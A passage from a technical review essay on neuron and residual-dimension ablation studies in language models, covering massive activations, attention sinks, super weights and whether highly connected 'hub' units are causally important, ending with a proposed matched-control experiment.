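| Keystone | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Removing units with large weights lowered Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score by 64 points, compared with 6 points for random units. This is some of the best available evidence that strongly connected parts of a language model tend to be important.

The experiment has limits as a test of hub neurons. Typical row and column norms can differ between matrices, so the high-norm set might come mostly from one kind of matrix. That alone would not explain the result for Qwen, because zeroing random units within each kind of matrix never lowered its mathematics score below 62.8%. The high-norm units could still be concentrated in a few sensitive layers, which the experimenters did not control for. They also don't report how many of the high-norm units are keystone units.

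### Units selective for language

An older study selected units by what they respond to. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the human brain. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, then used a t-test to find the units that responded most strongly to the sentences.

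AlKhamissi and colleagues count each residual dimension after each layer as a separate unit, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions has 131,072 units, and 1% of them is about 1,310. Five intact models all continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". After they ablated a random 1% of units, four of the models still did, and the fifth produced "lamb" instead of "dog". After they ablated the most language-selective 1%, all five produced gibberish.

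Across ten models and three language benchmarks, ablating 0.125% of the units had a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) when the units were language-selective and a small effect (0.1) when they were chosen at random. Within one benchmark, performance fell much more on judging grammar and sentiment than on two tasks that involve drawing inferences.

The controls were three random sets per model, each the same size as the selected set but not matched to it on layer or activation size. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not measure connectivity. Their units are also residual dimensions, so the damage from removing them provides little evidence about particular MLP neurons.

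### From a large weight to a huge activation

Some collapses of this kind have a known cause. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few activations in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. The paper counts an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in only two residual dimensions, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The two largest average about 2,557 and −1,507, while the median magnitude is 0.2.

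These values appear abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B, they are absent after the first layer and fully present after the second. Later preprints have traced how this happens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) examines Qwen3-4B, where the representations of the first token and the other tokens grow at similar rates before layer 7. Then one layer amplifies the first token's representation far more than the others. This layer's normalisation gains are unusually large in the dimensions where that representation is already large, and its MLP weights point in matching directions.

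The next step happens in an MLP neuron. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds a few "super neurons" in an early MLP layer whose read vectors have far larger norms than the rest. The gate vector of one of them, number 7890, closely matches the residual stream at the first token but not at later tokens, so the neuron's activation is enormous at the first token and small everywhere else. *House of Cards* (2024) similarly finds that in Llama-3-8B the huge value appears among the MLP's neuron activations before it reaches the residual stream.

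The neuron's write weights then multiply the value, and the results are added to the residual stream. If one of these weights is large, a single residual dimension receives almost all of the neuron's output. For example, an activation of 500 and a write weight of 3 would add 1,500 to that dimension. Yu and colleagues call a single down-projection weight a "super weight" if removing it badly damages the model.

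So at least some neurons behind massive activations are highly connected, measured by the norms of their read vectors. But a large weight isn't a reliable sign of such a neuron. The preprint *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated the removal test on ten models and confirmed that OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B depend on their super weights. Removing the largest weights did no harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B, however, even though the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.20) are larger than those in OLMo-1B (0.83). As neuron C showed, a large write weight has little effect if its neuron never has a large activation. Yet Qin and colleagues found 11 units that break the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B when zeroed together, so the model has a weak point that the size of its weights did not reveal.

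### Why the first token attracts attention

Once the massive activations are in the stream, later layers add too little to change them much. In LLaMA2-7B they stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. Every layer in between has to normalise a vector that two numbers dominate. With 4,096 dimensions, the divisor at the first token is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2557^2 + 1507^2}{4096}} \approx 46$$

After division, the two massive values are about 55 and −32, and a typical value of 0.2 becomes 0.004. So the next layer receives almost the same vector whatever the first word of the text was.

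Each attention head calculates its keys and values from this vector, so these are also nearly the same for every text. In the layers after the massive activations appear, attention scores between most tokens are negative, while scores toward the tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. The softmax function turns this gap into a large difference in attention. If one token has a score of 1 and 100 others have a score of −6, the first receives 92% of the attention. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

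A head reads the same vector from the sink each time, so the sink adds a constant to the head's output. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model uses massive activations as a bias term, a fixed number that the architecture does not otherwise supply at that point. To test this, they trained small GPT-2 models with an extra learned key and value in every head. These models performed as well as ordinary ones but did not develop massive activations. The model needs the constant, but it can do without these particular units if the constant comes from somewhere else.

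### A constant or a signal?

The same study most clearly shows why the replacement value matters. At the layer where massive activations first appear, Sun and colleagues set them either to zero or to their averages over 100 other texts. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five benchmarks, on which guessing would score about 40%.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B: perplexity / accuracy | LLaMA2-13B: perplexity / accuracy |
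|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 / 68.95% | 4.88 / 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite / 36.75% | 5,729 / 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 / 68.94% | 4.88 / 71.92% |

In LLaMA2-7B, the intervention changes at most four activations. Setting them to zero breaks the model, but setting them to their means has no noticeable effect. Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized activations also does no harm.

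Neuron A in the toy network behaved the same way. Zeroing these activations breaks the model, but they carry almost no information about the text. The largest one in LLaMA2-13B has a mean of −1,277.5 and a standard deviation of 14.6, so zeroing it produces a squared change about 7,700 times as large as mean ablation does.

Qin and colleagues did not test whether the critical units in "The Achilles' Heel of LLMs" also supply a constant, which they could have done by replacing the units' activations with their means. They argue that the units are not merely outliers in scale, because the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision. But this only rules out rounding errors, since zeroing a massive activation would break a model at any precision.

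Another of their experiments is more revealing. They multiplied the activations of the critical units by different factors and measured perplexity:

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,000 | 21,900 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |

Reversing the sign of the activations did far less damage than removing them. If the units carried information in their activation values, reversing the sign should do at least as much damage as removal. Massive activations would explain the result better, because the normalisation divisor depends on the squares of the activations and so doesn't change when the sign does.

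They could also explain why any one of four units is enough. In the LLaMA2-7B example, removing the larger of the two massive values lowers the divisor only from 46 to about 24, because the remaining one still dominates the vector. If both are removed and all the other values are about 0.2, the divisor falls to about 0.2. Every ordinary value then becomes more than 200 times larger than the next layer normally receives.

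This explanation is plausible but unproven. It doesn't account for the collapse at a factor of 0.3, where a massive activation should still dominate. Ranking units by activation size also failed to find the critical sets, although a unit with a huge activation at one token could rank low if the ranking used an average over all tokens. Replacing the critical units' activations with their means would test the explanation directly.

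*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* ran such a test on its keystone units. It replaced each unit's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with either its average over a response or its value at the response's first token. All four scores were again zero. The paper concludes that the model needs the exact activation at every token, which would mean that the keystone units carry a signal.

That conclusion depends on which average replaced the unit's activation. Suppose a unit has an activation of 2,000 at the first token of a 1,000-token text and 0 at all the others. Its average is 2, and setting it to 2 everywhere removes the spike almost as completely as zeroing would, even though the spike is the same in every text. An average over the response alone would be 0, because the first token is in the prompt. If the replacement also applied to the prompt, it would have erased any constant that the model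 needs at the first token. If it applied only to the response, this objection doesn't hold, and the case for a signal is stronger.

A fairer test would use a separate average for each kind of token. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), a preprint that extends the test by Sun and colleagues to more model families, uses one set of averages for starting tokens and another for the rest. Leaving the first token out of the ablation is simpler, but it isn't always enough. *House of Cards* reports that in Mistral-7B the massive activations are at the first full stop unless the text begins with a special start token. Researchers therefore have to find where the massive activations occur in each model before deciding which tokens to exclude.

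## What happened when hub neurons were zeroed

Zheng and colleagues ran the most direct test of hubs. In the January 2026 version of their preprint, they built a correlation graph of the units in a middle layer for each of five Qwen2.5 models and zeroed the 1% of units with the highest degree. They then tested the models on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

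| Units zeroed (1% of the layer) | Loss of MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | under 1% |
| Most active | at least 20% |
| Highest degree | 45.4% to 69.8% |

The units are not MLP neurons, and Zheng and colleagues did not check whether the hubs differ from other units in ways besides their connections. If the units were neurons and the hubs differed only in their connections, the result would come close to settling whether highly connected neurons are causally important.

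### From correlations to hubs

To build a graph, the researchers ran a model on a text and recorded the activation of every unit in one layer at every token, including the first. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between each pair of units. GPT-2 small has 768 units per layer, so each text produces a table of about 590,000 correlations.

The researchers first used the graphs for prediction. For each model, they collected about 10,000 texts and trained a probe to predict a text's perplexity from its correlations. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a linear probe explained 85% to 86% of the variance in perplexity on new texts, while a linear probe on the units' activations explained only 40% to 42%. With just 1% of the correlations kept, the graphs still explained more than 60%.

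Text length may account for part of this. The texts had between 256 and 1,024 tokens, and models usually predict longer texts better because later tokens have more context. Length also affects the correlations. Two unrelated units typically have a chance correlation of about 0.06 over 256 tokens and 0.03 over 1,024, and a probe that takes hundreds of thousands of correlations as input might detect this difference.

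Prediction alone could not show that the model uses anything in the graph. An earlier version of the preprint left open whether any particular structure in the graphs had a causal role, and Zheng and colleagues ran the hub experiment to try to find out. In Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, they found that nearly 40 units were hubs in every sample. The graphs also changed little with the subject of the text, and the average graphs for ten academic subjects all had correlations above 0.9 with one another. Zheng and colleagues call this stable pattern a default network, by analogy with the brain's.

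The ablation set the top 1% of units to zero at every token. That was nine of the 896 units in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 51 of the 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B.

They also pruned the units with the lowest degree. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, pruning the lowest tenth reduced MMLU accuracy by 2.86%, and pruning the lowest quarter reduced it by 11.73%. These results would show that low-degree units are especially dispensable only if pruning a random tenth and a random quarter reduced accuracy more. The random sets in the hub experiment can't serve as the comparison because they contained only 1% of the units.

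An appendix reports the same hub test on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. The model had to count the objects in a picture, with answers from 3 to 10. Zeroing the highest-degree 1% of neurons reduced accuracy the most, and zeroing the most active 1% also reduced it far more than zeroing a random 1%.

### Did every model fall to chance?

The accuracy losses in the hub experiment could be percentage points or shares of the original accuracy. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B help determine which. The model still scored just over 51% after the 11.73% loss from pruning, and zeroing its hubs reduced its accuracy by 57.5%.

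| If the losses are | Intact model | A quarter of units pruned | Hubs zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the original accuracy | 58% | 51% | 25% |
| Percentage points | 63% | 51% | 5% |

Guessing among four options would score 25%. The model could score 5% only if it mostly stopped giving valid answers, so the first reading is more likely.

On that reading, all five models may have fallen to chance. A model that starts at 46% and ends at 25% has lost about 45% of its accuracy, and one that starts at 83% and ends at 25% has lost about 70%. These are close to the smallest and largest losses that Zheng and colleagues report. Larger models lost more, but if all five fell to chance, this would reflect only their higher starting scores, not a greater dependence on hubs.

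A fall to chance is still a very large effect for so few units, but it doesn't show how many of them were needed. If zeroing two of the nine hubs in Qwen2.5-0.5B were enough to lower accuracy to 25%, the other seven could be irrelevant and the result would be the same. MMLU accuracy would also fall to chance whether the model had lost its knowledge of academic subjects or could no longer process text at all.

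Zeroing hubs did more damage than zeroing the most active units, and the accuracy floor does not explain the difference. If anything, the floor makes the difference look smaller than it is, because accuracy could not drop below it.

### Dimensions, not neurons

Zheng and colleagues call their units neurons, but the number of units per layer matches the width of the residual stream. They list 768 for GPT-2 small, whose MLP layers each have 3,072 neurons. The damage from zeroing hubs is therefore little evidence about any particular neuron. Halfway through the 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B, a hub dimension holds contributions from about two dozen attention layers and as many MLPs, and we can't tell from its degree which neurons, if any, are responsible for its correlations.

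Unit 894 in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which the preprint calls a "STEM neuron", is of the same kind. Zheng and colleagues held single units at fixed values between −2 and 2 and recorded how the model's answers changed. Holding unit 894 fixed changed answers to science and engineering questions 3.57 times as much as answers to social science questions. They found it by testing units one by one, so the ratio probably overstates how specialised it is unless it also holds on new questions.

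### Are the hubs just large activations?

Some residual dimensions carry massive activations, and zeroing a few of them can break a model even when their values are constant. The hubs may include such dimensions, which would explain why zeroing so few units does so much damage and why the same units recur as hubs in every sample.

A massive activation could also give a dimension a high degree. Suppose the ordinary activations of every unit have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to those of other units. At the first of $t$ tokens, unit $i$ jumps by $h_i$ and unit $j$ by $h_j$. Their correlation is then roughly

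$$r_{ij} \approx \frac{h_i h_j}{\sqrt{(t+h_i^2)(t+h_j^2)}}$$

In a text of 256 tokens, two units that both jump by 5 at the first token have a correlation of only 0.09. If one of them jumps by 1,000 instead, the correlation rises to 0.30, and that unit has the same correlation with every other unit that jumps by 5. It could easily have the highest degree in the layer, even though only the first token connects it to the other units.

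The effect is stronger in short texts. With 100 tokens, the correlation is 0.45 instead of 0.30. In their main text, Zheng and colleagues say the hub counts come from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, but in a figure caption they say MMLU. If they used MMLU questions, which are often short, the first token would have had more influence on the ranking.

The comparison with the most active units counts against this explanation, but its strength depends on how one measures activity. Take a unit with an activation of 1,000 at the first of 256 tokens and about 1 at the others. It would rank below a unit that stays at 6 throughout if ranked by average absolute activation (4.9), but far above it if ranked by root-mean-square activation (62.5). If the first activation were −1,000, a ranking by signed average could place the unit near the bottom.

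If the most active 1% included the dimensions with massive activations, zeroing that 1% should have done about as much damage as zeroing the hubs. It did less, so in that case something else about the hubs must matter. If the ranking by activity missed those dimensions, the comparison doesn't test the explanation. Either way, the result shows that zeroing units with high activity on that measure doesn't always do as much damage as zeroing the hubs. But the most active units may include some of the hubs, and they are not a matched control, which would need to be as active as the hubs but less connected.

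Other experiments confirm that removing a few dimensions can do this much harm. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, a preprint from August, Wang (2026) deleted the two residual dimensions with the largest root-mean-square activations in each of six models, at the input of every layer and again before the final matrix. This raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.8 to 8.4 nats, compared with at most 0.2 for two random directions. The largest rise, in Pythia-6.9B, multiplied perplexity by more than 4,000.

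A set of nine could also include the three or four critical units that Qin and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They report that critical units are mostly in the outer layers, whereas Zheng and colleagues zeroed units in a middle layer. But what an early layer writes to a residual dimension stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so zeroing that dimension in a middle layer could also remove it. Comparing the two lists of units would be an easy way to check whether they overlap.

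This evidence is indirect. Zheng and colleagues zeroed the hubs at every token, including the first, and report neither mean ablation nor controls matched on activation size, so it remains a hypothesis that massive activations explain their result. LLaVA allows a quick check because its 7-billion-parameter version 1.5 model is built on a fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B. If neither of LLaMA2-7B's two massive dimensions, 1415 and 2533, is among LLaVA's hubs, the hypothesis is doubtful, at least for that model.

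### Linked heads

Wang's main experiments avoid several of these problems, although they test a different idea. They measure connections from the weights, using what Wang calls the coupling coefficient:

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

Here $W$ is the matrix through which one component writes to the residual stream, and $R$ is the matrix through which a later component reads from it. For two neurons, $C$ is the absolute cosine between the first neuron's write vector and the second neuron's read vector, so rescaling either vector doesn't change it. For random directions in a $d$-dimensional stream, $C^2$ averages $1/d$, which gives a chance level to compare each connection with.

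In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between attention heads were strong enough to count as links. A standard network-clustering algorithm sorted the linked heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence.

Wang then tested whether this community does the copying. Each prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by the same block. GPT-2 small had a loss of 12.61 on the first block because random tokens can't be predicted. On the second block it could copy, and its loss fell to 0.21. The difference, 12.40, measures how well it copies. Wang replaced the output of every head in the community with its mean and recorded how much of this difference disappeared.

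| Model | Heads in the community | Copying lost | Lost with controls matched by layer | Lost with controls from outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
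| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

(A loss above 100% means that the model predicted the second block worse than the first.)

The results are convincing for the two smaller GPT-2 models and fairly good for Pythia-160M. The controls are weaker in the other three. GPT-Neo-125M lost most of its copying whichever heads Wang removed, so it provides no evidence either way, and Wang treats it as a caveat. In GPT-2 large, the community makes up a quarter of all heads, and removing that many random heads does noticeable harm. In Pythia-2.8B, the community is so big that half of each layer-matched control set had to come from the community itself. A second, much better control for that model removed 443 heads from outside the community and hardly affected copying.

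In GPT-2 small, removing the five induction heads alone reduced copying by 60.8%, and removing the other 25 heads in the community reduced it by 72.9%. In GPT-2 medium, removing the five induction heads reduced copying by only 4.7%, but removing the rest of the community reduced it by 75.4%. Grouping heads by their weights had put together heads that can stand in for one another, a relationship that ablating heads one at a time would probably have missed.

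These are good reasons to think that connections reveal which components work together, but they don't show that the best-connected components matter most. Wang chose this community because it contained the induction heads, left the other four intact, and did not rank heads by their total number of links.

A second experiment comes closer to a test of hubs. Wang identified the ten directions in the residual stream that the attention heads, the embeddings and the final matrix share most, then chose the two most closely tied to a token's position. Deleting these two directions destroyed 82% to 96% of copying in six models, while deleting random directions destroyed at most 3%. In the three GPT-2 models, the two directions overlapped little with the dimensions that have the largest activations, so large activations probably don't explain the effect there.

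However, wide sharing alone did not produce the full effect. In Pythia-160M, deleting the two most widely shared directions, chosen regardless of whether they had to do with position, destroyed only 46% of copying, compared with 95.8% for the two that Wang selected. Deleting a direction also removes any constant it carries, so this experiment has the same weakness as zero ablation.

### Linked neurons

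An appendix to Wang's preprint contains the best available test of actual MLP neurons. Wang ranked the neurons by how well their write vectors line up with what the five induction heads read, summing $C^2$ over the heads and their queries, keys and values. Wang then replaced the top neurons' activations with their means. Each control was the median result from five random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer as the top set.

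| Neurons removed | GPT-2 small: copying lost (control) | Pythia-160M: copying lost (control) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% (0.0%) | 0.2% (0.3%) |
| 300 | 3.4% (0.1%) | 4.2% (0.9%) |
| 1,000 | 19.5% (0.1%) | 37.1% (5.1%) |

Ranking neurons by their weights alone identified some that matter more for copying than others in the same layers. Because Wang replaced activations with their means, the loss of a constant output can't explain the difference. But Wang had to ablate 1,000 neurons, or 2.7% of the total, to produce a sizeable effect, whereas Zheng and colleagues caused a collapse with 1% of the residual dimensions in a single layer.

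Several things limit what we can conclude. With five control sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. Zeroing one random set of 300 neurons in Pythia-160M destroyed 17.9% of copying, over four times as much as zeroing the 300 chosen neurons. Zeroing the top 1,000 in that model raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.42, compared with 0.09 for the controls, which means much of the damage was not specific to copying. In GPT-2 small, the rise was only 0.11, compared with 0.05 for the controls. Wang did not match the controls on activation size. The ranking counts only connections to five heads, so a neuron near the top may not be a hub in the whole model.

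Wang found that neurons with strong direct connections tend to have correlated activations. In GPT-2 small, 2,066 pairs have a cosine of at least 0.5 between one neuron's write vector and the other's read vector. On ordinary text, the activations in these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Structural and functional connectivity agree to some extent for the strongest links, but nobody seems to have checked whether the same neurons are hubs by both measures.

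### No replication yet

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the hub ablation. The nearest follow-up is an October preprint, *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026), which builds correlation graphs of attention heads in six language models. It reports that these graphs are small-world networks, with tightly connected clusters but only a few steps between any two heads. It uses each head's connections within and between clusters to decide how heavily to prune different parts of the model. This lowered perplexity by up to 20% compared with other ways of distributing the same amount of pruning. Connectivity therefore helped to decide what to keep, but 20% was the best case, and a ranking only slightly better than its rivals can still improve pruning.

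In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin also looked for hubs, using 16,384 transcoder features per layer in two small Gemma 3 models. They linked features that were active together over a million tokens of text. The resulting networks had hubs with interpretable meanings, and several of the networks' properties were numerically similar to those of networks in the brain's cortex. The abstract mentions no ablation, and a resemblance to the cortex is not evidence that the model needs its hubs.

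Groups of units that are active together have done better in causal tests than hubs, perhaps only because more people have tested them. Wang cites a 2026 preprint by Xu that groups attention heads by co-activation and compares the effects of ablating these groups with those of ablating matched random sets. The preprint *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) ablates and amplifies groups of features that are active together. High activity was a poor guide to importance when the experimenters extended a translation task to transcoder features. Ablating the most active features often changed the output very little, and the experimenters could identify causal groups for only seven words.

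### Separating connectivity from activation size

A decisive experiment would compare units that are equally active but differ in degree. One of the smaller Qwen2.5 models would be suitable, since the original result also needs repeating. The test should cover both residual dimensions, to match the work of Zheng and colleagues, and MLP neurons, to address the question about neurons.

1. **Measure degree** in five layers spread through the model, on texts kept only for this purpose. Leave out the first token and any other token with massive activations, and check that the ranking holds at several thresholds.
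2. **Match the sets.** For each high-degree unit, find a low-degree unit in the same layer with nearly the same mean and standard deviation, measured over the same tokens.
3. **Ablate each set in three ways:** zero it at every token, zero it everywhere except the tokens left out in step 1, and replace it by its own means everywhere except those tokens.
4. **Measure the loss on new texts.** Start with a single unit and increase the number gradually, so that the model doesn't go straight from intact to broken.

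Different explanations predict different results:

| What makes hubs damaging to remove | Zero, all tokens | Zero, special tokens spared | Mean, special tokens spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes at a few special tokens | hubs worse | no difference | no difference |
| A constant that later layers rely on | hubs worse | hubs worse | no difference |
| Ordinary activation size | no difference | no difference | no difference |
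| A varying signal that goes with high degree | hubs worse | hubs worse | hubs worse |

Only the last row would support the idea that highly connected neurons carry information the model especially depends on. Even then, the ablation might miss a real effect that occurs only at the spared tokens, so the first column is still useful.

To compute a p-value, the experimenter also needs random sets matched in the same way but with no restriction on degree. Running the two ablations that spare the special tokens in five layers each gives ten tests. With 200 random sets per layer, the smallest possible p-value after correction for ten tests is 10/201, just under 0.05. Running all three ablations in five layers on the random, high-degree and low-degree sets takes 3,030 runs over the test texts for each set size. That is a lot, but the models are small and no training is needed.

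Step 2 could fail if the hubs' activations are too extreme to match. Dropping the unmatched hubs might then remove the ones whose zeroing caused the damage. In that case, the small GPT-2 models in which Sun and colleagues prevented massive activations would be a better choice. If removing hubs from those models still did more damage than removing matched units, massive activations could not be the reason.
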